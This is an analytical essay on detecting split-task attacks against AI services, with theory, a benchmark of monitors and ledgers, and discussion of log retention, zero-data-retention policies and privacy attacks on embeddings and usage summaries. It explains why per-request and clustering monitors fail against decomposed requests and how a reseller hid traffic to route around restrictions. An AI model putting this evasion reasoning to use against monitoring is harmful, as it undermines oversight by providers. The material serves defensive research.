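Suppose that over a term 10 honest students ask the tutor for lemma A, 40 for B and 20 for C, and the exam student asks for each lemma once. The tutor cannot tell her requests from theirs. If it refuses her request for A with probability p, it also refuses an average of 10p honest requests. For B the average is 40p, and for C it is 20p. Refusing A to everyone therefore stops her for certain while blocking ten honest requests, the fewest possible.

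The tutor may have more than one exam problem to protect. Suppose 15 honest students want the least-requested lemma of a second problem. Let D be the number of harmless requests the tutor must block to stop every task, which here is 10 + 15 = 25. Let B be the number it is willing to block on average, and let S be the attacker's chance of success on whichever task is easiest for him. The tutor has to stop each task with a probability of at least 1 − S, so it must block at least D(1 − S) harmless requests. Rearranging gives the limit:

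S = 1 − B/D,

or zero if B is larger than D.

If the tutor accepts five wrongful refusals on average, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 5/25, or 80%. The ideal defence achieves this with a single random draw, which gives a 20% chance of refusing every request for both of the least-requested lemmas and an 80% chance of refusing nothing. Separate draws for the two problems would cause the same number of wrongful refusals on average and leave the attacker with an 80% chance on each problem, but the chance of success on at least one would rise from 80% to 96%.

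Sun and colleagues applied the formula to their 91 programming tasks, which need 365 pieces. With one matched control per piece, D is 91, so full protection blocks 91 of 365 controls, or 24.93%. With the 11,393 controls they collected, D is 1,998, which gives the 17.54% mentioned earlier. A service willing to block at most 1% of those controls could block about 114, and even an ideal defence would then leave the attacker a 94% chance of success.

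### The limit with repeated attempts

People who get a refusal often ask again. Let R be the number of times anyone will ask for a piece before giving up. Let β be the share of harmless requests that the service blocks, counting the repeats. Let d be the share of harmless users whose piece is the least-requested one of some task. The limit becomes

S = 1 − β / (d(R − (R − 1)β)).

To withhold a piece from someone who asks R times, the service must refuse all R requests, and harmless users who want the piece are refused R times too. Suppose the service withholds the chosen pieces with probability x. On average, each harmless user then receives Rdx refusals and makes 1 + (R − 1)dx requests, because refused users ask again. Dividing refusals by requests gives β, and solving for x gives the fraction in the formula.

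With d = 0.0506 and β = 1%, the attacker's chance is 80.2% with one attempt, 90.1% with two and 98.75% with sixteen.

That increase depends on how the service counts its mistakes. The 1% cap is a share of requests, so a harmless user who is refused sixteen times counts towards it sixteen times. The cap therefore lets the service turn away 1% of harmless users if each gets one attempt, but only 0.063% if each gets sixteen. If the service instead limited f, the share of harmless users who never get their answer, the formula would be 1 − f/d, and repeated attempts would make no difference. I think f is the more sensible thing to limit, so I wouldn't treat 98.75% as the inevitable result of letting people ask again.

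Repeated attempts do hurt real defences, however, because the ideal defence refuses a piece every time and a real one is less consistent.

### What the formulas assume

The most important assumption is that the service cannot tell the attacker's requests from the harmless ones. Given everything it can see, each request for lemma A must be equally likely to be the exam student's. If she can make several attempts, this must remain true after every refusal. If wording, timing or account makes her requests stand out at all, a defence can do better than the formulas allow.

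The formulas also assume that each task has only one complete set of pieces and that no piece belongs to two tasks. A second set would help the attacker, as Dirichlet's theorem would help the exam student. If tasks shared pieces, one refusal could stop several of them, which would help the service. When Sun and colleagues recalculated with 80% of the pieces shared, full protection required blocking 13.41% of controls instead of 17.54%.

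The formulas assume that each piece of the task has at least one honest user who wants it. A provider can refuse a piece that no honest user wants without affecting honest users. It may therefore gain more by finding out which pieces of a dangerous task have little honest demand than by improving its classifier.

### When honest users come back

A defence may be able to tell accounts apart even when it cannot tell their requests apart. Suppose all the honest requests for lemma A come from a school's account, which asks for it every week, and the exam student uses a new account. The tutor can refuse each account's first request for A. The school loses one request and then gets its proofs as usual, but the exam student gets no proof of A if she asks only once.

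In the calculations by Sun and colleagues, an ideal defence could stop every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of matched controls (91 of 11,393, or one per task) under the most favourable grouping of harmless users. In the least favourable grouping of the same requests, every harmless user also arrived through a new account, and stopping the attacks meant blocking 17.54% of controls.

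Real services presumably fall somewhere between. Sun and colleagues sampled 800 random groupings and applied a rule of this kind, blocking 1% of controls. The median attack success rate was 80.2%, with rates from 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of groupings. A provider could use its own logs to work out where it falls in that range, but outsiders can't, because public collections of chatbot conversations don't reliably show which accounts belong together or who shares answers.

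This kind of protection has two weaknesses: its refusals fall mainly on new customers, which every honest user is at first, and it weakens with repeated attempts. If the service still blocks no more than 1% of harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success in the most favourable grouping rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen (again counting requests, not users).

### Ten policies on the same requests

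The experiment used small programming tasks related to cybersecurity, which the researchers ran only in a closed test environment. They started with 500 invented tasks and used nine to develop the procedure. Of the other 491, 262 met their conditions for a true decomposition attack, including automated tests of each piece and of the assembled program. The main collection is the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched controls.

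For each piece, the researchers chose one request from the matched set to be the attacker's and treated the rest as harmless. They repeated this 64 times, rotating the attacker's role among the requests while keeping the text, order and accounts the same, so a defence couldn't succeed by recognising a style of writing. Because the requests are indistinguishable by design, the experiment shows how practical defences perform under that condition, but not how often the condition holds for real attackers.

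Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests, which had nothing to do with the protected tasks. The researchers set each defence's thresholds on separate data, then ran it on 21 tasks from 20 families that they had held back. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attack success (%) | Matched controls blocked (%) | Ordinary requests blocked (%) |
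|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple classifier based on words | 94.61 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Clustering monitor | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequential monitor with a running summary | 97.64 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Judge with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.44 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Judge reading a list of neutral records | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ledger filled by matching requests to known pieces | 93.88 | 1.42 | 0 |
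| Exact ledger shared by all users | 0 | 22.34 | 0 |

The sequential monitor was the best practical defence within both caps, but 97.64% of attacks still succeeded against it. Three others stopped slightly more attacks but blocked too many matched controls. The remaining four stopped none. Three of these, TwinGate, the clustering monitor and the judge with neutral records, let everything through because the researchers found no useful threshold for them within the caps.

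A defence that could pick out the attacker would block a larger share of the attacker's requests than of the matched controls. No policy within the caps did this by a wider margin than chance could explain. When the last policy in the table succeeded, it did so by blocking a large number of both.

On 11 further families that no defence had trained on, the sequential monitor cut attack success to 2.54%, but it did so by blocking 64.73% of matched controls. When the researchers chose the best thresholds with full knowledge of the results, attack success was 96.29% with 1% of controls blocked and 60.25% with 10% blocked. It reached zero only when the defence blocked 65.40% of controls. Tuning the thresholds can therefore shift the balance between stopping attacks and blocking controls, but it didn't remove the trade-off.

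The defences did better when fewer honest users asked for the pieces. With one harmless request for each attack request, the sequential monitor stayed within the caps and held attack success to 39.77% on the new families. With about 11.6 harmless requests for each attack request, attack success was at least 99.43% under every policy that stayed within the caps, and it reached 100% under all of them with a second attempt.

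Sun and colleagues also included an easier setup to check that their test could detect a working defence. In this setup, attackers succeeded on the first attempt 8.75% of the time against the simple classifier and 0% of the time against the ledger of matched pieces. Allowing a second attempt raised both rates to nearly 99%. Anyone who claims that a defence stops split tasks should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had.

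### How far to trust the experiment

The theorems and the exact ledger, which had perfect labels, don't depend on the quality of the experiment. The figures for practical defences are weaker evidence because several of these defences were at a disadvantage.

Four of them used a small language model, with about two billion parameters, as the judge and showed it only the first 400 characters of each request. Almost every matched control opened with a background passage longer than this, so the judge seldom saw the actual request. Without the passage, the judges' scores separated attack requests from controls little better than chance, as did Granite Guardian's. The main conclusion therefore probably holds, but a stronger judge that read whole requests might have achieved a better trade-off.

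TwinGate had a similar problem. The version in this test read only the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request, and more than half of those tokens could be text that the controls had in common. Fixing this made TwinGate better at recognising sensitive requests, but it still had no usable threshold, because it gave nearly all of them almost the same score. The original tests by Sun and colleagues were also easier, because TwinGate had trained on similar data. This test had long programming requests and many honest users who wanted the same thing.

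The choice of tasks probably made the problem look harder than it is. A task could enter the main collection only if every piece had at least ten controls, which excluded tasks with a piece that hardly any honest user wants. Those are the tasks a service can block with the least disruption to honest users.

All the tasks are invented programming exercises, and tasks in other subjects may split differently. The main test has only 20 families, many of them built similarly to the training families. The paper is also a recent preprint. I would rely on its argument about identical logs and treat the percentages as results from one demanding simulation.

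### Why clustering monitors did better

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* caught most split campaigns in its designers' tests, but the adapted version caught none here. Its designers attribute their result to "subtle features shared by subtasks", which come from the common objective. In those tests, the pieces of one campaign all concerned a single cybersecurity exercise, so they could resemble one another more than they resembled the surrounding traffic. The designers had not added honest users who wanted the same pieces.

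Those attack requests were distinguishable from the harmless ones in Sun and colleagues' sense, so the formulas don't apply to them. The designers say their monitor helps only when the pieces leave enough related evidence to cluster. Unlike the other monitor, the original read the agents' whole conversations and used a stronger judge, so some of the difference may be unrelated to matched controls.

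The same pattern appears when a company copies a rival's AI model by collecting that model's answers through thousands of accounts and training its own model on them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, finds that the requests alone can reveal such a campaign only when its traffic looks more unusual than that of every harmless group active that week. Students with the same homework deadline, for example, are ordinary users who also send similar requests at the same time.

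Khilar gives a limit on detecting campaigns that behave exactly like such a group. Suppose the harmless group appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of the weeks without a campaign. Then no test can catch the campaign in more than α/π of the weeks in which it runs. For example, if the group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the limit is 5%.

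The three main detectors were tested on 17 weeks of real chatbot traffic not used to design them. They caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But one of them also raised an alarm in 87% to 88% of weeks when a harmless team ran a standard maths test from several accounts, about as often as it caught copying (86%). None of the detectors caught a campaign made up of randomly chosen requests from real users.

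Real attackers sometimes leave obvious traces. According to Khilar, Anthropic linked more than 3,500 accounts in one copying campaign because they all used the same fixed prompt. Providers should use such evidence, even though a more careful attacker could avoid leaving it.

If a campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can add up weak evidence over time. Khilar gives the average wait for the best possible test as about ln(1/α) / G weeks, where G measures how different a week with the campaign looks from a week without it. With α at 1% and G at 0.5, the wait is about nine weeks. Adding up evidence works against model copying, which takes thousands of requests over a long period, but it helps much less against a task split into six pieces, which the attacker may finish in an afternoon.

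Khilar's figures also come from favourable conditions, because the copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of accounts in each test, far more than they would on a large service. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

### What this means for a ledger with a proof

A gate that keeps ledgers can provably prevent any ledger from containing a complete protected set, but whether this protects anything depends on whose answers each ledger records.

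If a defence keeps one ledger per linkable group, its proof can be correct while every attack succeeds. The three accounts in the tutor's log have the ledgers {A}, {B} and {C}. None is complete, so the gate's guarantee holds, yet the exam student has her solution. A better theorem prover or more accurate labelling of the requests would not help, because separate ledgers failed in the simulation even with perfect labels.

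With a single ledger for everybody, the proof covers every possible way of sharing answers, but the defence loses 22.34% of matched controls on the main test and 25.49% on the 11 new families.

The service blocks some of these controls because it must decide before later requests arrive. If it had the whole log in advance, it could refuse the least-requested piece of each task, which would have blocked about 17% of the same controls. With a live ledger, it must instead refuse whichever piece is left after it has released the others. If the tutor releases A and C first, it must refuse B to everyone from then on, even though B is the lemma that most students want. Deciding live probably adds a moderate number of blocked controls, because rarely requested pieces tend to be requested last.

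About a quarter of the harmless requests for protected pieces fail. If few requests concern these pieces, those failures make up a much smaller share of all traffic. Sun and colleagues warn that this smaller figure can hide how much a defence obstructs harmless use.

A proof could aim for an intermediate guarantee that no group of up to k accounts can complete a task together. Privacy researchers already work with guarantees like this. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies services that put several customers' documents in one AI search system. Its guarantee holds only if the number of colluding accounts doesn't exceed an assumed maximum. If a larger group's requests don't follow the patterns the audit expects, the audit can pass even though the guarantee doesn't apply.

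For split tasks, there are few options between the two extremes. If k is 2, the tutor's gate must refuse any lemma that would let two accounts complete the set, but three accounts with one lemma each can still complete it. If k is 3, the gate has to behave like a single ledger for everybody, because three lemmas can be spread over at most three accounts. In general, a task with n pieces needs at most n accounts. The tasks in the simulation had between two and six pieces, so a gate that protects against groups of six accounts would have to refuse the same requests as one that protects against everyone.

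A service could also run both kinds of ledger. *DProvDB* (2023), a design for databases with several analysts, limits what each analyst can learn and also what all of them could learn together if they colluded. But *Big Bird* (2025), which studies privacy limits in web browsers, finds that when a shared limit operates alongside separate ones, a single party can learn more than its own limit allows, even without colluding. Similarly, a student who asks the tutor only for lemma C and is refused because of the shared ledger could infer that other people have already received A and B.

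A provider could use the shared ledger only for the few tasks whose success would be disastrous, where refusing a quarter of the related honest requests may be acceptable. It would have to rely on separate ledgers for everything else, and the proofs for those ledgers guarantee protection against splitting only if each person has one account and keeps the answers private. No proof about the log can establish either condition, so the provider would need other evidence, such as identity checks.

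## What must be stored to check histories, and who bears the cost?

Any defence that looks beyond one conversation must store some information about earlier requests, almost all of which come from people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most business requests for up to 30 days but exempt some approved customers. In 2026 both had to decide whether the exemption should apply to their strongest models, whose misuse could do the most harm.

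### What each defence keeps

Some defences need the full text of old requests, while others can work from numbers or short records.

| Defence | What it keeps after a conversation ends | Does it need to know the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation monitors, such as TurnGate | Nothing | No |
| Brown and colleagues' buffer | The text and scores of each user's 30 most suspicious requests | Yes |
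| Magnet | A yes or no for each piece of each known attack | Yes |
| Clustering monitor | Clusters of embeddings, with the text and scores of suspicious conversations | No |
| TwinGate | Embeddings of each request and the decision on it | No |
| Liao and colleagues' retriever and judge | An embedding and the text of each request | No |
| Capability ledger | The pieces that each party has received | Yes, unless all users share one ledger |

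Magnet's record of the exam student would be three digits long, but leaking a short record can do more damage than leaking a long one. A row of digits could show that a chemistry student has four of the five pieces of an incendiary weapon, without the transcripts that would show what she asked and probably why.

Short records are also hard to recheck. If experts describe a new kind of attack, Magnet can't search old sessions for pieces of it unless the service still has the answers. A provider also needs those answers to check whether a flag was a mistake. This is probably the best argument for keeping full text even when a defence could run on less.

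Account identifiers are of limited use for checking histories because several people may share an account. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account that turned out to be a relay reselling Claude to more than a dozen unrelated customers. Thousands of employees can likewise send requests through one company's access key. To separate these people's histories, the provider would need to store more personal data, including an identifier for each person.

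### How far back a defence can look

A defence can't connect a new request to one the service has already deleted. Suppose a service deletes everything after 30 days, and an attacker asks for the six pieces of a task eight days apart. He finishes in 40 days, and the service never holds more than four of the six pieces at once. A monitor that needs only two related requests to raise an alert might still catch him, but one that needs the complete set can't. If he waits 31 days between requests, the service never holds more than one piece at a time, and he finishes in about five months.

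Someone developing a weapon might wait that long, unlike a student with a week to complete an exam, although the attackers in the known cases mostly worked faster. One researcher described in Anthropic's report planned bird flu experiments with Claude over several weeks, so a 30-day record could have covered much of that work, but a three-day record very little.

With steady traffic, the amount of stored text is proportional to how long requests are kept. Keeping them for a year instead of 30 days would expose about twelve times as much text to theft. How much more misuse the longer period would catch depends on how patient attackers are.

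A service can also keep some records longer than others. Anthropic keeps the suspicion scores of flagged chats for years after deleting the text. Old scores can show that an account has looked suspicious before, but not which pieces its user received, so they can't replace a ledger.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

The table gives the companies' own terms and the date of each version. The terms for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The terms for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, come from OpenAI's *Your data*.

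| Service | Terms as of | Ordinary requests and answers | Flagged requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | July 2026 | Deleted within 30 days after the user deletes them | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API | November 2025 | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Claude's strongest models, standard business terms | October 2026 | 30 days | May be kept longer |
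| OpenAI API | November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to protect the service or others |

If people on Claude's consumer plans let Anthropic train on their chats, Anthropic may keep those chats much longer, for up to five years, without identifying details.

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store requests and answers after processing them. OpenAI grants it to API customers case by case and makes them responsible for their own users' conduct. It never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic also limits it to qualified business accounts. Individuals therefore have the least chance of avoiding storage, although what they tell a chatbot may be as private as any company's plans.

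Under this arrangement, OpenAI still stores uploaded files and some saved conversations until the customer deletes them. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

Providers still check requests that they don't store. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction on its own. Anyone who split a harmful task over several interactions therefore faced only single-interaction checks, which splitting is meant to evade.

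### Whether the exemption covers the strongest models

Anthropic withdrew the exemption for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required at least 30 days' storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on every platform, including other companies' clouds. The rule overrode existing zero-retention contracts, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through.

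Anthropic expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, November 2026). Customers did object, and in August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. OpenAI was testing a system in which automated checks cover related interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure.

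OpenAI's terms still allow it to withdraw the exemption from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. In one version, OpenAI stores the customer's requests in encrypted form, and its staff don't read them unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves another version for investigating or preventing severe risks, and in that version its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

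Anthropic changed its approach in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring data in a cloud account the customer controls. An early version opened to eligible customers on 23 November. It still requires 30 days of storage, so, as Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) points out, zero retention now means only that Anthropic doesn't hold the record.

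Until the system was ready, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work. On Amazon's cloud, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. The exemption fits poorly with the argument for the June rule, because Anthropic could no longer compare stored requests from the exempt customers. It presumably decided that established companies doing internal work posed little risk. If so, it was relying on knowing who its customers were, which it could not have learned by analysing their requests.

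Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers' cloud providers bill them for storing and moving the data. Metz reports that Anthropic expects the extra storage fees to be "immaterial". Investigating the alerts may cost customers more, since their employees take over that work from Anthropic's reviewers.

### A reseller that hid its traffic

Anthropic's September report describes a platform whose operators used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its traffic. It served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and the operators routed traffic through the United States to get round that restriction. The platform also sent blocked requests about the chikungunya virus to a rival model. Anthropic began to investigate in May 2026, after its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a chikungunya grant application.

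The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, so the per-request safeguard worked, but the channel prevented anyone from later comparing the requests that the classifier let through. Anthropic still worked out what the platform was for, perhaps because its developers also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside the channel. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operators returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the research.

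Anthropic concludes that it can offer advanced biological help safely only if it keeps data and verifies its users' identities. The case gives limited support for keeping data. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm or describe them as splitting a task, and it can't know what the missing records would have shown. It lists abuse of zero data retention among the methods that state-linked researchers routinely use, but describes it in detail only in this case. Anthropic also had an interest in publicising the case, because it had imposed an unpopular storage rule three months earlier.

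### Why hospitals, banks and law firms want nothing stored

Many legitimate organisations have good reasons to use the same kind of channel. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports discussions with more than 100 customers, including banks, health companies and law firms. When a company lets a new supplier store its data, it has to tell its own customers and update its contracts with them. Rules in some industries also restrict who may see certain information, such as drug-safety reports, unpublished financial information and what clients tell their lawyers in confidence, and these rules usually exclude reviewers at AI companies.

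A lawyer who asks a chatbot to test the weak points of a client's defence, for example, puts the client's secrets into the request. Even a careful reviewer who read it would learn something the client had told only the lawyer.

Hospitals can meet the rules through zero data retention, but sometimes they have other options. The US health-privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to have a special contract with a supplier that handles patient records. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that organisations with the right HIPAA settings can use Claude Code under such a contract without zero data retention, while others still need it. OpenAI also lets customers with a health-data contract process patient data on some services that retain it. So US law doesn't rule out storage altogether, although a hospital may have promised its patients or partners more than the law requires.

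Storing histories can also protect the customer. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a criminal used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Monitoring over time can reveal that a key is suddenly being used in ways unusual for its owner, which a check on single requests would probably miss.

### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which includes most conversations linked to a person's account. Its data-minimisation rule limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. Its storage-limitation rule forbids them to keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The regulation doesn't specify how many days a company may keep a chat.

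A company also needs a legal ground for using personal data, and for security monitoring the most likely one is "legitimate interests". To rely on this, the company must have a genuine interest, the monitoring must be necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble lists preventing fraud and protecting network security as examples, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary.

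A company plainly has a genuine interest in preventing people from assembling a weapon or a cyberattack, but it is less clear that it needs 30 days of everyone's full text to do so. If checking Magnet's short records caught as many attacks as checking full transcripts, storing the transcripts would be hard to justify. If ten days of storage caught nearly as many attacks as 30, the other 20 days would also be hard to justify. Anthropic argues that detection requires data from "a meaningful period of time", but it doesn't explain why that period is 30 days. It could test the figure by counting how many of its confirmed cases it would have missed with a shorter record.

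The GDPR has stricter conditions for information about health, religion and political opinions, and a company's legitimate interests are not enough to meet them. Users often mention such things to chatbots, so a log of every conversation will contain them even though the company is not looking for them.

Business customers share the legal burden. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), OpenAI handles personal data on the customer's behalf for purposes that include monitoring for abuse. The customer must therefore be able to justify the monitoring to its own clients and employees. Source code and business plans mostly aren't personal data, so contracts and industry rules matter more for them than the GDPR does.

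### When a court wants the logs

Other people can demand stored logs for purposes unrelated to safety. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence. OpenAI had normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it, but now it had to keep deleted chats from users who had no part in the dispute.

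OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under terms the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved for the case. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

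The preservation order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no records of their requests. For everyone else, it showed that a court can override a promise to delete data after 30 days. Storing the logs with the customer doesn't remove this risk, since a court could order the customer to produce them.

### What users risk

Thieves can steal stored requests, and sometimes requests that a provider has promised not to store. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts to AI services. Dragos detected breaches at three providers, and someone tried to use stolen keys to Amazon cloud accounts within hours. Zero data retention did not prevent the leaks. McDaniel's account is second-hand, and he works for GitGuardian, which sells protection against leaked passwords and keys. But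 his main point is sound, because deleting data after processing doesn't protect it from a thief who copies it during processing.

The provider's terms may not protect users who go through a reseller. Anthropic reports that operators of proxy services often save users' exchanges without telling them, and that some AI companies buy these records to train their own models.

Providers limit who can read what they store. Anthropic's employees can't read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, for example after an automated flag, and the system logs every access in a form the reviewers can't alter. Human review intrudes on privacy, but it is also how wrongly flagged users get cleared. Under OpenAI's new system, staff don't see the text even after a flag, so a customer who wants to appeal may have to share it themselves.

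Wrongful flags, like wrongful refusals, most affect people such as security researchers and virologists. Under its API terms, Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation for two years instead of 30 days. Suppose a virologist has ten conversations each working day, and a classifier wrongly flags one in 200. About one of her conversations would be wrongly flagged each month, and the provider could be holding about 25 of them at any time.

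That error rate is invented, because the companies' retention terms include no figures for wrongful flags. The terms also don't require the companies to delete a conversation early if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it. The closest real evidence comes from Anthropic, which searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic selected these projects by institution, not by flag, so the result isn't a false-positive rate, but it does show that investigators looking for dangerous research will examine a lot of harmless work.

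People who know that a company stores their questions may also stop asking about an illness, a divorce or a controversial experiment. How often this happens with chatbots is unclear, and a provider can't find out from its logs because the questions never arrive. Businesses' reactions are easier to observe. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are considering open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. A company that runs such a model on its own computers keeps its requests private, but no outside provider can then check them for misuse, one at a time or together.

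## Can histories be checked without keeping readable logs?

A provider can check histories without keeping a readable log, but every method has drawbacks. Storing less makes it harder to correct mistakes and to search old requests for new dangers. If the provider keeps the text but prevents people from reading it, users have to trust hardware or software that few of them can inspect. Almost every method also links each person's requests, which is itself an intrusion.

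### A log, a ledger and a score

Suppose the exam student already has proofs of lemmas A and B from the AI tutor and now asks for C. The university could have kept the full text of her earlier requests and answers, a ledger with one yes-or-no entry per lemma, or a single risk score.

| Record | What it contains | Can it justify refusing C? | Can the student contest it? | Can the university recheck it for a new danger? |
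|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | All requests and answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ledger | A: yes, B: yes, C: no | Yes, if the entries are right | Partly | Only for dangers made up of A, B and C |
| Risk score | 0.8 out of 1 | No | No | No |

The ledger is the smallest of the three that can explain the refusal: she has A and B, and C would complete the solution. A score of 0.8 can trigger a refusal without showing the reason for it.

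Now suppose the tutor had given the student only a hint about A, and the system wrongly recorded a full proof. With the log, a lecturer can read the answer and correct the entry. With the ledger, the student can point to the wrong entry but can't prove that it is wrong. With the score, she wouldn't know what to dispute. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports similar mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers, which wrongly flagged requests for advice on CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anyone reading those conversations could see in seconds that they were harmless, which a score alone wouldn't show.

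If the lecturer later realises that Dirichlet's theorem also solves the exam problem, the university can search the log for students who already have a proof of it. The ledger has no entry for that theorem, so it would help only if the new danger were a different combination of lemmas it already records.

The university could also leave the text with the student and store only a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. To contest a refusal, she would show the text, and the university would check it against the fingerprint. This works for appeals, but it doesn't help the university check old conversations for newly recognised dangers, because an attacker is unlikely to hand his over.

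Anthropic already keeps scores after deleting the text they came from. Ledgers such as Magnet's are still research systems.

### Turning embeddings back into text

TwinGate and the clustering monitor compare requests by their embeddings. Software can often recover the words of a request from its embedding, even though a person can't read a list of 1,536 numbers.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether text can be recovered from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, using sentences of 60 to 80 characters. One model guesses the text from the numbers. The attack then embeds the guess and compares the result with the original numbers, and a second model revises the guess up to five times. For an embedding model sold by OpenAI, the attack recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capital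 letters and stray spaces. Training the two models took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

The health-related sentences were short questions, many probably with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so the 47.4% figure doesn't apply to medical records. Long conversations should also be harder to recover exactly, because the same number of values has to represent more text. But an inexact recovery can still embarrass the user. Someone who suspects what a user asked can also embed the guess and check how closely it matches the stored embedding.

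According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every such attack it surveys needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and their embeddings. Keeping the embedding model secret would therefore hinder a thief who stole only the database, but it would not protect users from the provider, which has the model.

Adding random noise to the embeddings makes the text harder to recover, but *TextCrafter* (2025) warns that stronger noise can also make the embeddings less accurate for their intended use. That would be a serious problem for a defence against splitting, which already struggles to separate similar requests with different goals.

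Keeping only embeddings also means that no judge can read the earlier requests, so it would suit TwinGate but not the clustering monitor.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, lets staff study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a description of each group. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In Anthropic's own test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after the final check.

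Clio needs the original text, so the provider must still have the conversations, although Clio limits who reads them. Clio is also less private when Anthropic uses it to look for misuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these runs omit the minimum group sizes and the final check, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. In one such run, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them.

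Clio is good at finding many accounts that do the same thing, but the pieces of a split task differ from one another. It would probably group the student's request for lemma B with other students' requests for B, not with her own requests for A and C. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Even the more private version may leak personal information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They planted conversations designed to manipulate Clio's summaries, and could then learn a target's illness in up to 65% of cases, knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom. They succeeded less often when Clio processed more conversations at once.

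Anthropic considers this attack impractical against the real system. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that an attacker wouldn't know a study's research question or when it was collecting conversations, and that few planted conversations would survive random sampling. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from summaries it was about to publish, and they identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider planted conversations, and that outside researchers who now design studies with Anthropic, or people they know, could have the inside information an attacker needs. The audit is good evidence about the published summaries, but it doesn't show whether someone who prepared in advance could extract more.

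*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives published summaries a firmer privacy guarantee by using differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect them. The same limit also prevents the summaries from exposing a lone attacker.

Summaries are also hard to check. When outside researchers used the system, some of their questions led it to sort conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations.

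### Codes in place of names

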